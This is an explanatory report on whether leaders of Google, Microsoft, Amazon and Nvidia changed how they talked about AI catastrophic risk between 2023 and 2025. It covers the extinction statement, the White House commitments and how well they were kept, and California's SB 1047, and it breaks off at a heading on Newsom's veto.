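# How Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia leaders changed the way they talk about AI risk, 2023 to 2025

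## What is the claimed shift, and how can it be tested?

In 2023, senior people at Google and Microsoft signed a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and their employers made safety promises to governments. By early 2025, the leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia spoke in public mostly about opportunity, infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead of China. Several observers saw this as a change of position. They may be right, but the two sets of remarks are hard to compare because they came from different people addressing different audiences.

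On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. In February 2025, when governments and companies met in Paris for an international summit on AI, the news site Axios headlined its report "'Don't miss out' replaces 'doom is nigh' at Paris' AI summit". Three months later, Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw "a notable shift in posture" among some of the industry leaders at a Senate hearing.

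Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of institutions, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Extinction risk is the extreme case, in which humanity does not survive. An executive can stop mentioning extinction but still worry about other catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most such worries concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time or close to them, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

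The newer language is often a competitiveness framing, meaning that it presents AI policy mainly as a contest between countries in which the chief danger is falling behind. Not all optimistic statements fit this definition. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out", he was talking about forgone benefits and did not mention a rival country.

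### The companies and the people who speak for them

In this report, Google includes its parent Alphabet and its laboratory Google DeepMind. It builds the Gemini family of frontier models, uses them in its own products and rents computing power to other firms. Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Pichai heads both Google and Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the laboratory's chief executive until a restructuring on 5 August 2026. He now chairs the laboratory and is Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to model delays and departures.

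Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI assistants for office work. It is a large investor in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and relied on OpenAI's models for most of the period. By August 2026 it was building its own frontier models and aimed to become self-sufficient in the long term, according to the head of its "superintelligence" team (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Satya Nadella is chairman and chief executive. Brad Smith, the vice chair and president, usually represents the company before governments, and in September 2026 he also took charge of its communications (Bishop, 2026, *Internal memos*). Mustafa Suleyman runs the Microsoft AI division.

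Amazon makes most of its AI money through Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers and offers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers. It has also invested heavily in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Amazon's chief executive is Andy Jassy.

Nvidia, led by chief executive Jensen Huang, designs the chips that most developers use to train large models, so the other three companies are among its customers. According to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or related technology to other countries, directly affect its revenue.

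The main dates are these:

- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- July to September 2023: all four companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, meaning public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. Nvidia joins last.
- 12 September 2023: Smith testifies to a Senate subcommittee about regulating AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Seoul hosts a second summit in May 2024.
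- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a state bill that would have placed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- 20 January 2025: Donald Trump begins a second term as president.
- February 2025: the new administration issues a request for information (RFI), inviting public comment on its AI strategy. The Paris summit takes place the same month.
- 8 May 2025: Smith testifies to the Senate again.
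- July 2025: the administration publishes that strategy, the AI Action Plan.
- July 2026: staff of frontier AI companies ask the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, names Google among the signers' employers.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development. Hassabis endorses the call that evening, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. Huang is against a slowdown, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

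### What different kinds of speech can show

The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it checked each signature by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt about who agreed to the exact wording. But the statement gives no probability, date or policy, so a signer could oppose every AI bill of the next three years without contradicting it.

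Interviews are more detailed but much noisier, because answers depend on the question asked. In February 2023, Nadella told one interviewer that runaway AI, if it happened, would be "a real problem", according to a transcript that a reader posted beneath the Obsolete article. In June he told *WIRED* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". The two remarks, only four months apart, are compatible, but a writer who had only one of them could describe Nadella as worried or unworried, depending on which it was.

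Testimony to Congress seems most reliable on facts, such as what a company has built or tested. Company staff prepare the written version carefully, and a knowingly false statement to a congressional committee can be a crime even if the witness took no oath. Testifying under oath adds the risk of perjury. These penalties hardly apply to forecasts, and they don't apply to emphasis, which accounts for most of the alleged shift.

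Lobbying letters and replies to a government request for information (RFI) are good evidence of what a company wants but poor evidence of what its leaders fear. If a company asks Washington for preemption, a federal law or rule that overrides state laws on the same matter, it can be held to that position. But a letter may leave out catastrophe only because its writers judged that the reader would not care to hear about it.

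Regulatory filings, especially listed companies' annual reports to investors, have the opposite bias. Securities law punishes companies for hiding material risks, so their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. Listing AI misuse is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes, and a change in the wording from one year to the next is more informative.

### Comparing like with like

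The main trap in testing for a shift is that the people who signed the extinction statement in 2023 were often not the people who spoke in 2025. Hassabis and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed it, but none of the four companies' chief executives did. The claim that Google feared extinction in 2023 and missing out in 2025 rests on Hassabis's signature and Pichai's speech, so it could be true even if neither man changed his mind.

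Official events have the same problem. The caption to a group photograph from Bletchley Park in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) lists Hassabis and James Manyika for Google, Smith for Microsoft, and Adam Selipsky, then head of Amazon Web Services, for Amazon. It does not list Pichai, Nadella or Jassy. *Transcript* (Miller, 2023) shows that Nvidia's witness before the Senate subcommittee in September 2023 was its chief scientist, William Dally, not Huang. People also change employers. Suleyman signed the extinction statement as head of the start-up Inflection AI and joined Microsoft the following year, so a count of signatories by company would make Microsoft appear more worried in 2024 because it had hired him.

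A fair test compares statements by the same speaker at two dates, or at least statements made on the same kind of occasion. The best pair comes from Smith, who gave written Senate testimony for Microsoft twice, twenty months apart, under the same job title. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) stressed the critical role of legislation in overseeing AI. He was responding to a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which he called "a strong and positive step" in the passage that Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) reproduces. The framework would have created an independent oversight body and required developers of high-risk systems to register and obtain licences. GeekWire reported that Smith agreed with it in principle and compared the precautions such systems need to the safety brakes in elevators.

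Smith (2025) began *Winning the AI Race* with AI's potential to become the most useful tool people have ever invented. This time he asked for faster federal permits for AI's energy needs and more government data for training models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). He told the senators that the race would go to whoever got the rest of the world to adopt their technology most broadly. Axios (2025) quoted this remark and his call to "export with the right rules".

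Even these two hearings are not fully comparable. A Judiciary subcommittee held the first, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), and the Commerce Committee held the second, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Committees choose their own subjects, and a witness invited to talk about winning a race will probably do so. Comparing Smith's view of one policy, such as licensing, at both dates would help. Hassabis provides a second comparison, since he publicly endorsed other people's warnings in both May 2023 and September 2026, but he had left the chief executive's job five weeks before the later date.

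### Five accounts of the change

One explanation for the shift is that executives saw new evidence. Models became far more capable after 2023, researchers tested them, and executives may have lowered their estimate of the danger because of what they saw. The Obsolete article accepts that this is possible, but questions whether a chatbot's obedience is good evidence that anyone could control a far stronger system.

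The political explanation is that company leaders adapted to a change of administration. President Biden's administration had asked the companies for safety promises, whereas Trump's was hostile to regulation. Companies that depend on federal permits, contracts and export licences had reason to adopt the language of whoever was in office, so their leaders could have changed how they talked about AI risk without changing their private opinions.

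Executives may also have become sincerely worried about China. This explanation usually rests on the lead-as-safeguard argument, the claim that keeping the United States ahead of China in AI is the main protection against AI catastrophe. An executive who believes this still fears a catastrophe but has changed their mind about how to prevent it, and should be able to say what catastrophe they fear.

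Cynics tend to look first to business interest for an explanation, but they disagree about whether it leads companies to play down AI risk or exaggerate it. According to Obsolete, companies play down extreme risk because they do not want binding regulation and no longer need frightening stories to attract investors and engineers. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected the opposite in September 2026. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their warnings as "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the firms they govern. If self-interest can explain both playing down risk and warning about it, the explanation has to be tied to something that can be checked beforehand, such as what each company sells.

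It may also be that little changed. Obsolete's survey found that Elon Musk was the only sitting head of a big technology company to have said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Huang told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. On this view, the 2023 signers were never typical of their companies' leadership, and the apparent shift came from reporters quoting different people.

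| Account | Timing | Speakers | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Concern falls after reassuring test results and rises after bad ones | Scientists move first, at every company | Speakers cite findings |
| Political realignment | Talk changes around the November 2024 election and January 2025 | Those who deal with Washington change most | Phrases echo the administration's; remarks to other audiences change less |
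| Sincere worry about China | Talk changes after Chinese advances | People with no chips to sell say it too | Speakers still name catastrophes and back export controls that cost them money |
| Business interest | Talk changes when costly rules or large sales are at stake | Companies differ according to what they sell | Requests match revenue |
| No real change | No break at any date | Each person stays consistent; the mix of people quoted changes | The chief executives were already dismissive in 2023 |

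More than one of these explanations can be true at once. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a slowdown in 2026. Dates can separate some of the explanations. The fight over SB 1047 ended before the 2024 election, so anything the companies said against that bill can hardly be a response to Trump's victory. January 2025 is less helpful, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which alarmed many in the American industry, on the day of the inauguration. A change of tone that month would fit politics and fear of China equally well. Nvidia's position on export limits can help distinguish fear of China from the profit motive, because a chipmaker chiefly afraid of Chinese AI would accept limits on what it sells to China, while one chiefly protecting its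 sales would fight them.

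## What did the four companies say and promise about extreme risk in 2023?

Most of the prominent signers of the extinction statement from the four companies worked at Google. The Center for AI Safety's list includes Hassabis and two other DeepMind leaders, co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim. James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, also signed, as did Marian Croak, a vice president who worked on responsible AI. Microsoft's signers were Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates signed with his private office as his affiliation.

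None of the four chief executives signed, and neither did Smith. At Google and Microsoft, most of the signers ran research or technology. CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon had signed, and the Center's list has nobody from Nvidia. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang* calls Huang a notable absentee, though it wrongly counts Elon Musk among the signers.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had made the sentence easy to sign. He said that long statements can lose their core message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). Two months earlier, another open letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Time reported that the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed that letter. Hendrycks's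 sentence did not ask for a pause, and many of them signed it.

The list may also understate how many people inside the companies were worried. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had quit Google shortly before signing, and Meyer notes that he had avoided criticising any company while he worked there. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, was blunter than Sundar Pichai, who held the job in 2023. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, quotes Schmidt telling a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023 that AI was an existential risk, which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". Schmidt was thinking mainly of people misusing AI, not of AI escaping control.

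### What the chief executives said

Of the chief executives, Pichai came closest to the signers' view. In late March 2023, the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked him whether AI could lead to humanity's destruction. He said there was "a spectrum of possibilities" and that this outcome was "in one of the possibility ranges" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). He would not commit to the six-month pause. When asked why he couldn't just email his engineers to stop, he said that other companies would carry on and that he saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. He wanted regulation, and called AI "too important an area not to regulate".

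Pichai's best-known remark is harder to interpret. In April he told Scott Pelley of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that, at some point, "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". CBS left this out of the main broadcast and used it in an extra segment called "Overtime". Lovely's transcript shows that Pelley's voice-over then said the remark was about control of disinformation and fake images. The editing makes it impossible to tell whether Pichai meant only that, though he may well have meant something larger, given what he had told *Hard Fork* a couple of weeks before.

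In the main programme, which CBS News transcribed as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he said that society's institutions could not adapt as fast as the technology was changing. But he was optimistic because more people had begun to worry about AI early on than about any earlier technology. He admitted that nobody in the field fully understood why a model gave the answers it did. He also said that decisions about aligning AI with human values were not for a company to make.

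Hassabis and Manyika sounded calmer than Pichai on the same programme. When Pelley asked whether the pace of change would outstrip people's ability to adapt, Hassabis said he didn't think so. He called people an "infinitely adaptable species" and said they had taken to smartphones without effort. Manyika said that AI did not diminish humanity in any way. Both men signed the extinction statement about six weeks later, but Pichai did not sign it. Pelley did not ask Hassabis or Manyika about extinction in the broadcast, so they may just have been answering the questions they got.

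Grand language about AI's power is not a reliable sign of concern either. Pichai also called AI more profound than fire or electricity that month, but he had been saying so for years, according to Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*.

Nadella made his February remark about "runaway AI" in an interview with CBS as Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. The interviewer, Tony Dokoupil, mentioned that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said AI could go wrong in a way that meant "lights out for humanity". Nadella replied, according to CBS News' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on challenging Google with the help of AI*, that the way to deal with runaway AI was to "make sure it never runs away". He said companies should start with uses in which people are unquestionably in charge, then make the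 models safer and easier to explain, and only then consider other uses. He also spoke of "a new race", meaning the race against Google in search, and did not mention China.

Nadella repeated the argument about human control throughout 2023. That spring, NBC Philadelphia reported that he thought AI was "moving fast in the right direction" because people remained "in the loop", which he called Microsoft's design choice. In December he told a public radio interviewer that Microsoft had designed its AI as "a copilot, not as an autopilot", and that he expected legislators or regulators to have a say in what counted as safe deployment (Inskeep, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*).

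Nadella's June remark that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up" sounds less dismissive in context. The *WIRED* interviewer had asked whether he agreed with Altman that superintelligence was coming. Nadella replied that the industrial revolution had taken far too long to reach the parts of the world where he grew up, and that AGI could bring abundance to eight billion people. He was talking about whether AGI would arrive and what good it might do. He chose not to discuss what might go wrong, even though the interview was about superintelligence.

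Throughout 2023, Nadella treated loss of control as a real possibility that sensible product design would prevent. His reassurance depended on keeping a person in charge, but he had said in February that Microsoft might later move on to other kinds of use. He did not say how anyone would know when the models were ready for that.

Huang was more dismissive. In the *New Yorker* profile of November 2023, Stephen Witt describes watching a video of a robot that seemed to recognise its own hands, and feeling that humans would soon be obsolete. Huang told him, "I know how it works, so there's nothing there." He said it was no different from how microwaves work. When Witt asked whether an AI might someday kill someone, Bryan Catanzaro, another Nvidia executive, replied that electricity kills people every year.

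But at a public event described in the same profile, Huang told the audience about a "doomsday" AI that gets out of its computer, learns by itself and starts pressing "buttons of all kinds". He then laid down a rule: "No A.I. should be able to learn without a human in the loop." He may have proposed the rule because he thought the danger was real but easy to avoid, which would put him closer to Nadella than his breakfast conversation suggests.

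The usual quotations for Amazon come from its founder, Jeff Bezos, but they are weak evidence of the company's position in 2023. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, recorded that December, he says he left the chief executive's job a couple of years earlier and now spends most of his time on his rocket company, Blue Origin. Jassy, who was running Amazon by then, does not appear in Lovely's collection. Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Five years later he still expected AI to do more good than harm and thought it would probably help to save humanity. According to GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos on AI*, he said that people who were overly concerned "may be missing part of the equation", which was how much AI could help to stop humanity destroying itself.

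Bezos reached this view while accepting that the capabilities of large language models constantly surprised the people who built them. He told Fridman that the models were more like discoveries than inventions, and contrasted them with an airliner, whose engineers know in advance how it will behave. Many safety researchers start from the same premise, but would probably take it as a reason to slow down.

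### What the companies told governments

Microsoft made the most specific proposal of the four. On 25 May 2023, five days before the extinction statement, it published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, with a foreword by Smith. The company asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as electricity grids and water systems, so that people could always slow the system down or switch it off. It also wanted a new government agency to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. A developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities during the run, and let outside experts test the model before release.

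This would have been a heavy burden by the standards of the software industry, which has never needed a licence to release a product. It also went further than anything in the extinction statement. But when Smith presented the blueprint in Washington, he said his biggest concern about AI was deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video. In November he told reporters in London that there was no chance of AI more powerful than people within the next 12 months. He thought it would take years, perhaps many decades, but that the time to work on safety was now.

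Microsoft and Nvidia both testified at the Senate hearing on 12 September 2023. Smith backed the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, while Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. He said that an AI model was software limited by its training and inputs, and that people would always decide how much power to give it. He also argued that no country or company controlled a choke point in AI development, because developers abroad could get their computing hardware elsewhere.

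The last of these arguments suited a company that was selling chips into China under tightening American restrictions. It also counts against strict licensing at home, since a licence achieves little if developers can go abroad. Huang's remarks to the *New Yorker* could be attributed to his temperament, but Dally testified on Nvidia's behalf, so by September 2023 the company had taken a position.

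Nvidia joined the White House commitments on the same day. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), seven companies signed up in July, eight more in September and Apple a year later. All of them made the same eight promises. The first was to have people attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming, to look for dangers that included help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and the autonomous control of other systems. The White House also wanted companies to test whether models could copy themselves. Nvidia therefore promised to look for early signs of AI escaping control on the day its chief scientist called the idea science fiction. A company can promise to check for something it doesn't expect to find, and doing so carried little risk for Nvidia.

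The remaining promises were mostly about more ordinary matters. The companies promised to share information about risks, protect the weights of their unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-made images and sound, publish reports on what their models could do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

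The July promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Google's PaLM 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best one. That made sense for companies such as Nvidia, which were not building the most advanced models and might never have built one that the July wording covered.

On 26 July, five days after the first White House announcement, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for research on frontier-model safety. Amazon joined in May 2024. Nvidia had not joined by the end of 2024.

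In early November the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Only governments endorsed the declaration, so it isn't direct evidence of the companies' opinions. At Britain's request, Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, among others, had published their safety policies before the summit. On the second day, several governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, including for dangers to national security. This agreement was also voluntary, and Nvidia was not among the companies named in it.

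| Company | Joined the White House commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Bletchley testing agreement | White House score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | July 2023 | Founding member | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Founding member | Yes | 73.3% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Joined May 2024 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Not a member by the end of 2024 | No | 50.0% |

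### Did they keep the White House commitments?

The scores in the last column come from Wang and colleagues. They used the White House's wording to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then checked the 16 companies against each one. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. They settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

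Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, Microsoft 22 and Amazon 20, all above the average of 16. Nvidia met 15. OpenAI did best, with 25.

The four companies did worse on the promises most relevant to catastrophic risk. None of them earned the point for documenting red-teaming across all the dangers on the White House's list, or the point for sharing information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned those points, the second through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. Microsoft met two of the three indicators for guarding model weights, while Nvidia was one of 11 companies that met none.

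Other points were easy to get. All four companies received a full score for marking AI-made content, but so did companies that had nothing to mark because they made no audio or image models. Every company also got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing information, because they had all joined the same government consortium.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. The researchers could only measure what it had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep private how it protects its model weights. Nvidia's main business is chips, and Wang and colleagues say that some of the promises were a poor fit for companies that mostly do not build models. Nvidia's 50% score probably reflects that mismatch more than bad faith.

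The researchers also found that companies that signed in July scored much higher on average than those that signed in September, 69.0% against 44.6%. They doubt that extra time explains the gap, because even the later group had more than 15 months to publish something. They guess that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. If they are right, some of what looks like compliance in 2024 is work the companies would have done anyway, and the promises had less effect than the scores suggest. The study has only one cut-off date, so it cannot show whether any company's efforts increased or decreased over time.

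### Was the talk of extinction marketing?

Some critics did not believe the warnings even in 2023. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Meyer wrote that its lack of detail probably attracted leaders such as Altman. In this view, warning that their technology could end the world also advertised its power, and the statement did not commit them to any action that might limit their options later.

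Other critics complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI and not about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Hendrycks answered, as Time reported, that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms but just as reckless to focus only on them. The White House commitments give him some support, because most of them dealt with fairly ordinary harms even though the administration negotiated them at the height of the extinction debate. But the commitments, including the one to study bias, were voluntary, and many of these critics wanted binding rules.

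Other critics suspected regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of extinction to bring about rules that would hurt open-source competitors, who give their models away. A licence, for example, costs roughly the same for a large company as for a start-up, but the start-up may not survive the expense. Huang was still making a version of this argument in July 2026, when he told Axios that some companies hoped for government "regulations to their advantage" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

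The marketing and capture theories predict different behaviour, though people often conflate them. A company that only wants publicity should issue vague, frightening statements and avoid specific rules. A company that wants to keep out competitors should ask for specific rules, and need not frighten anyone to get them. The extinction statement fits the marketing theory fairly well, since it contained no specific demands. Microsoft's licensing plan looks more like capture. Microsoft could easily have afforded the licences, and it owned many of the data centres that would have needed them.

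But according to Lovely, an investigation published in November 2023 found that Microsoft had been influential in lobbying to keep general-purpose models out of the European Union's AI Act. The lobbying failed. It suggests that Microsoft's aim was not to burden smaller rivals, since the European law was a good opportunity to do that. Microsoft may have preferred rules that it had designed itself. It may also have been happy to propose a licence in Washington because Congress was unlikely to pass one.

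Lovely's main reply to the marketing theory is that the people with the most to sell were the least alarmed. Huang, whose company was earning more from the AI boom than almost any other, compared AI to a microwave oven. Bezos was optimistic, and Nadella spoke of abundance. If fear of extinction sold products, the heads of these companies would probably have used it, but most of them did the opposite. Meta, which also had a lot of AI to promote, had no signers.

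This reply fits Pichai less well, because he publicly admitted that the destruction of humanity was possible. A company can also benefit from a warning that someone else gives. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI before Altman signed, and Amazon announced a large investment in Anthropic four months after Amodei signed. Nadella and Jassy could profit from the impression that these start-ups were building something immensely powerful without frightening anyone themselves. The reply rules out the crude version of the theory, that the big technology companies made up the fear of extinction as a sales campaign, but it is less effective against the suspicion that some of them were content to let others spread that fear.

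### An uneven starting point

The companies' positions in 2023 differed so much that the same statement in 2025 could be a reversal for one company but not for another. If Huang called fears of AI "science fiction" in a later year, he would only be repeating what Dally had told the Senate. Amazon's leaders had given no warnings that they could withdraw, so it is fairer to judge Amazon by whether it kept its promises.

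Microsoft and Google had more room to change their positions than Amazon and Nvidia did. Smith had asked Congress for a licensing system, so dropping that request would be a change of policy, whatever he said about the future of humanity. Pichai had told *Hard Fork* that he saw no effective way to pause AI development without governments, so it would be fair to ask what he would do if a government offered to help.

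## What did the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 show?

In 2024 a California bill gave the companies their first real chance in the United States to accept legal duties about catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in February. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored it. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so having headquarters in Washington State did not exempt Microsoft and Amazon.

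### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 applied only to "covered models", which it defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), using computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, noted that no known model had yet used that much computing. The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data.

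The duties all concerned "critical harms". These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them, and anything comparably grave. The list covered both misuse and loss of control, and it included harms far smaller than extinction. Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told Lovely that they were much more concerned with catastrophes of this size than with extinction.

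The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill in June, before its biggest changes. That version required a developer to secure a covered model against theft and misuse before training it, and to be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to test the model and put safeguards in place, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, an outside auditor would have to certify compliance. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

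SB 1047 also mattered to Microsoft, Amazon and Google because they rent out computing power. Anyone running a large enough cluster would have had to find out who was buying enough computing to train a covered model, and why. The operator would also have had to keep those records for seven years, be able to cut the customer off, and publish a uniform price list.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could ask a court to award damages or order the model shut down or deleted. Civil penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. On a $100 million model, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, which Google could easily afford. Damages after a catastrophe, or the loss of the model, would have cost far more.

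The committee stressed that SB 1047 did not create a licensing system. Developers would not need the state's permission to train or release a model, so in this respect the bill was milder than the licensing Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

Wiener softened the bill further on 15 August. According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), he dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. He also changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Developers would now publish their safety protocols, since the bill no longer created the office that was to receive them.

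Accounts differ on how early the attorney general could still step in. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described a power to sue only after a disaster. But Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes a letter in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. Amodei is probably right, because Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove enforcement before harm, and his letter was listing what remained.

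### Where each company stood

Google openly opposed SB 1047, telling lawmakers that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). Google was predicting that AI companies would prefer to build elsewhere, and it could predict this and still believe that AI is dangerous. The prediction was doubtful, though, because the law would still have applied to a company that moved to Texas and kept doing business in California.

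The Markup also reports that opponents concentrated on the bill's testing requirements and other safety provisions, which they said would cost start-ups too much. Under the amended bill, though, these provisions would have applied to a start-up only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. Opponents replied that fear of liability would stop larger developers from giving away models that start-ups depend on. Google, Microsoft and Meta wrote long letters to lawmakers but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections, which Google declined to discuss.

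A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on the bill, though it preferred a national law. The Markup mentions Microsoft's letter in a passage about the bill's opponents, and the company also proposed substantial amendments, but a company can ask for changes to a bill without taking a side on whether it should pass. Lovely published the lobbyist's remark on the day of the August amendments, so it probably describes Microsoft's attitude to the tougher version that preceded them. Microsoft might have been expected to show more enthusiasm, since it had recently asked Congress for licensing. Still, it did not campaign against the bill as Google did.

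Amazon's position is less clear. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, complained of months of intense pushback from "Google and Amazon themselves". Lovely reports no statement by Amazon about the bill, but lists the company as a member of TechNet, a trade association that opposed it. Membership is weak evidence of a company's own opinion, since Anthropic also belonged to TechNet and came to think the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Nvidia seems to have taken no public position. It had less at stake than its customers because most of the duties fell on model developers and cloud operators.

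Trade groups did much of the public arguing. Michigan Public (2024) reported that groups representing Google and Meta had lobbied against the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter from eight organisations to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In the letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the groups objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and called the critical harms "theoretical". That contrasts sharply with the extinction statement. But Chamber of Progress says it does not speak for its individual corporate partners, so it would be unfair to attribute the word "theoretical" to Google or Amazon.

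Some of the companies' staff disagreed with their employers. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from Google DeepMind, asked Newsom to sign the bill. Geoffrey Hinton also supported it. None of the executives still at Google or Microsoft who had signed the extinction statement appears to have joined them.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

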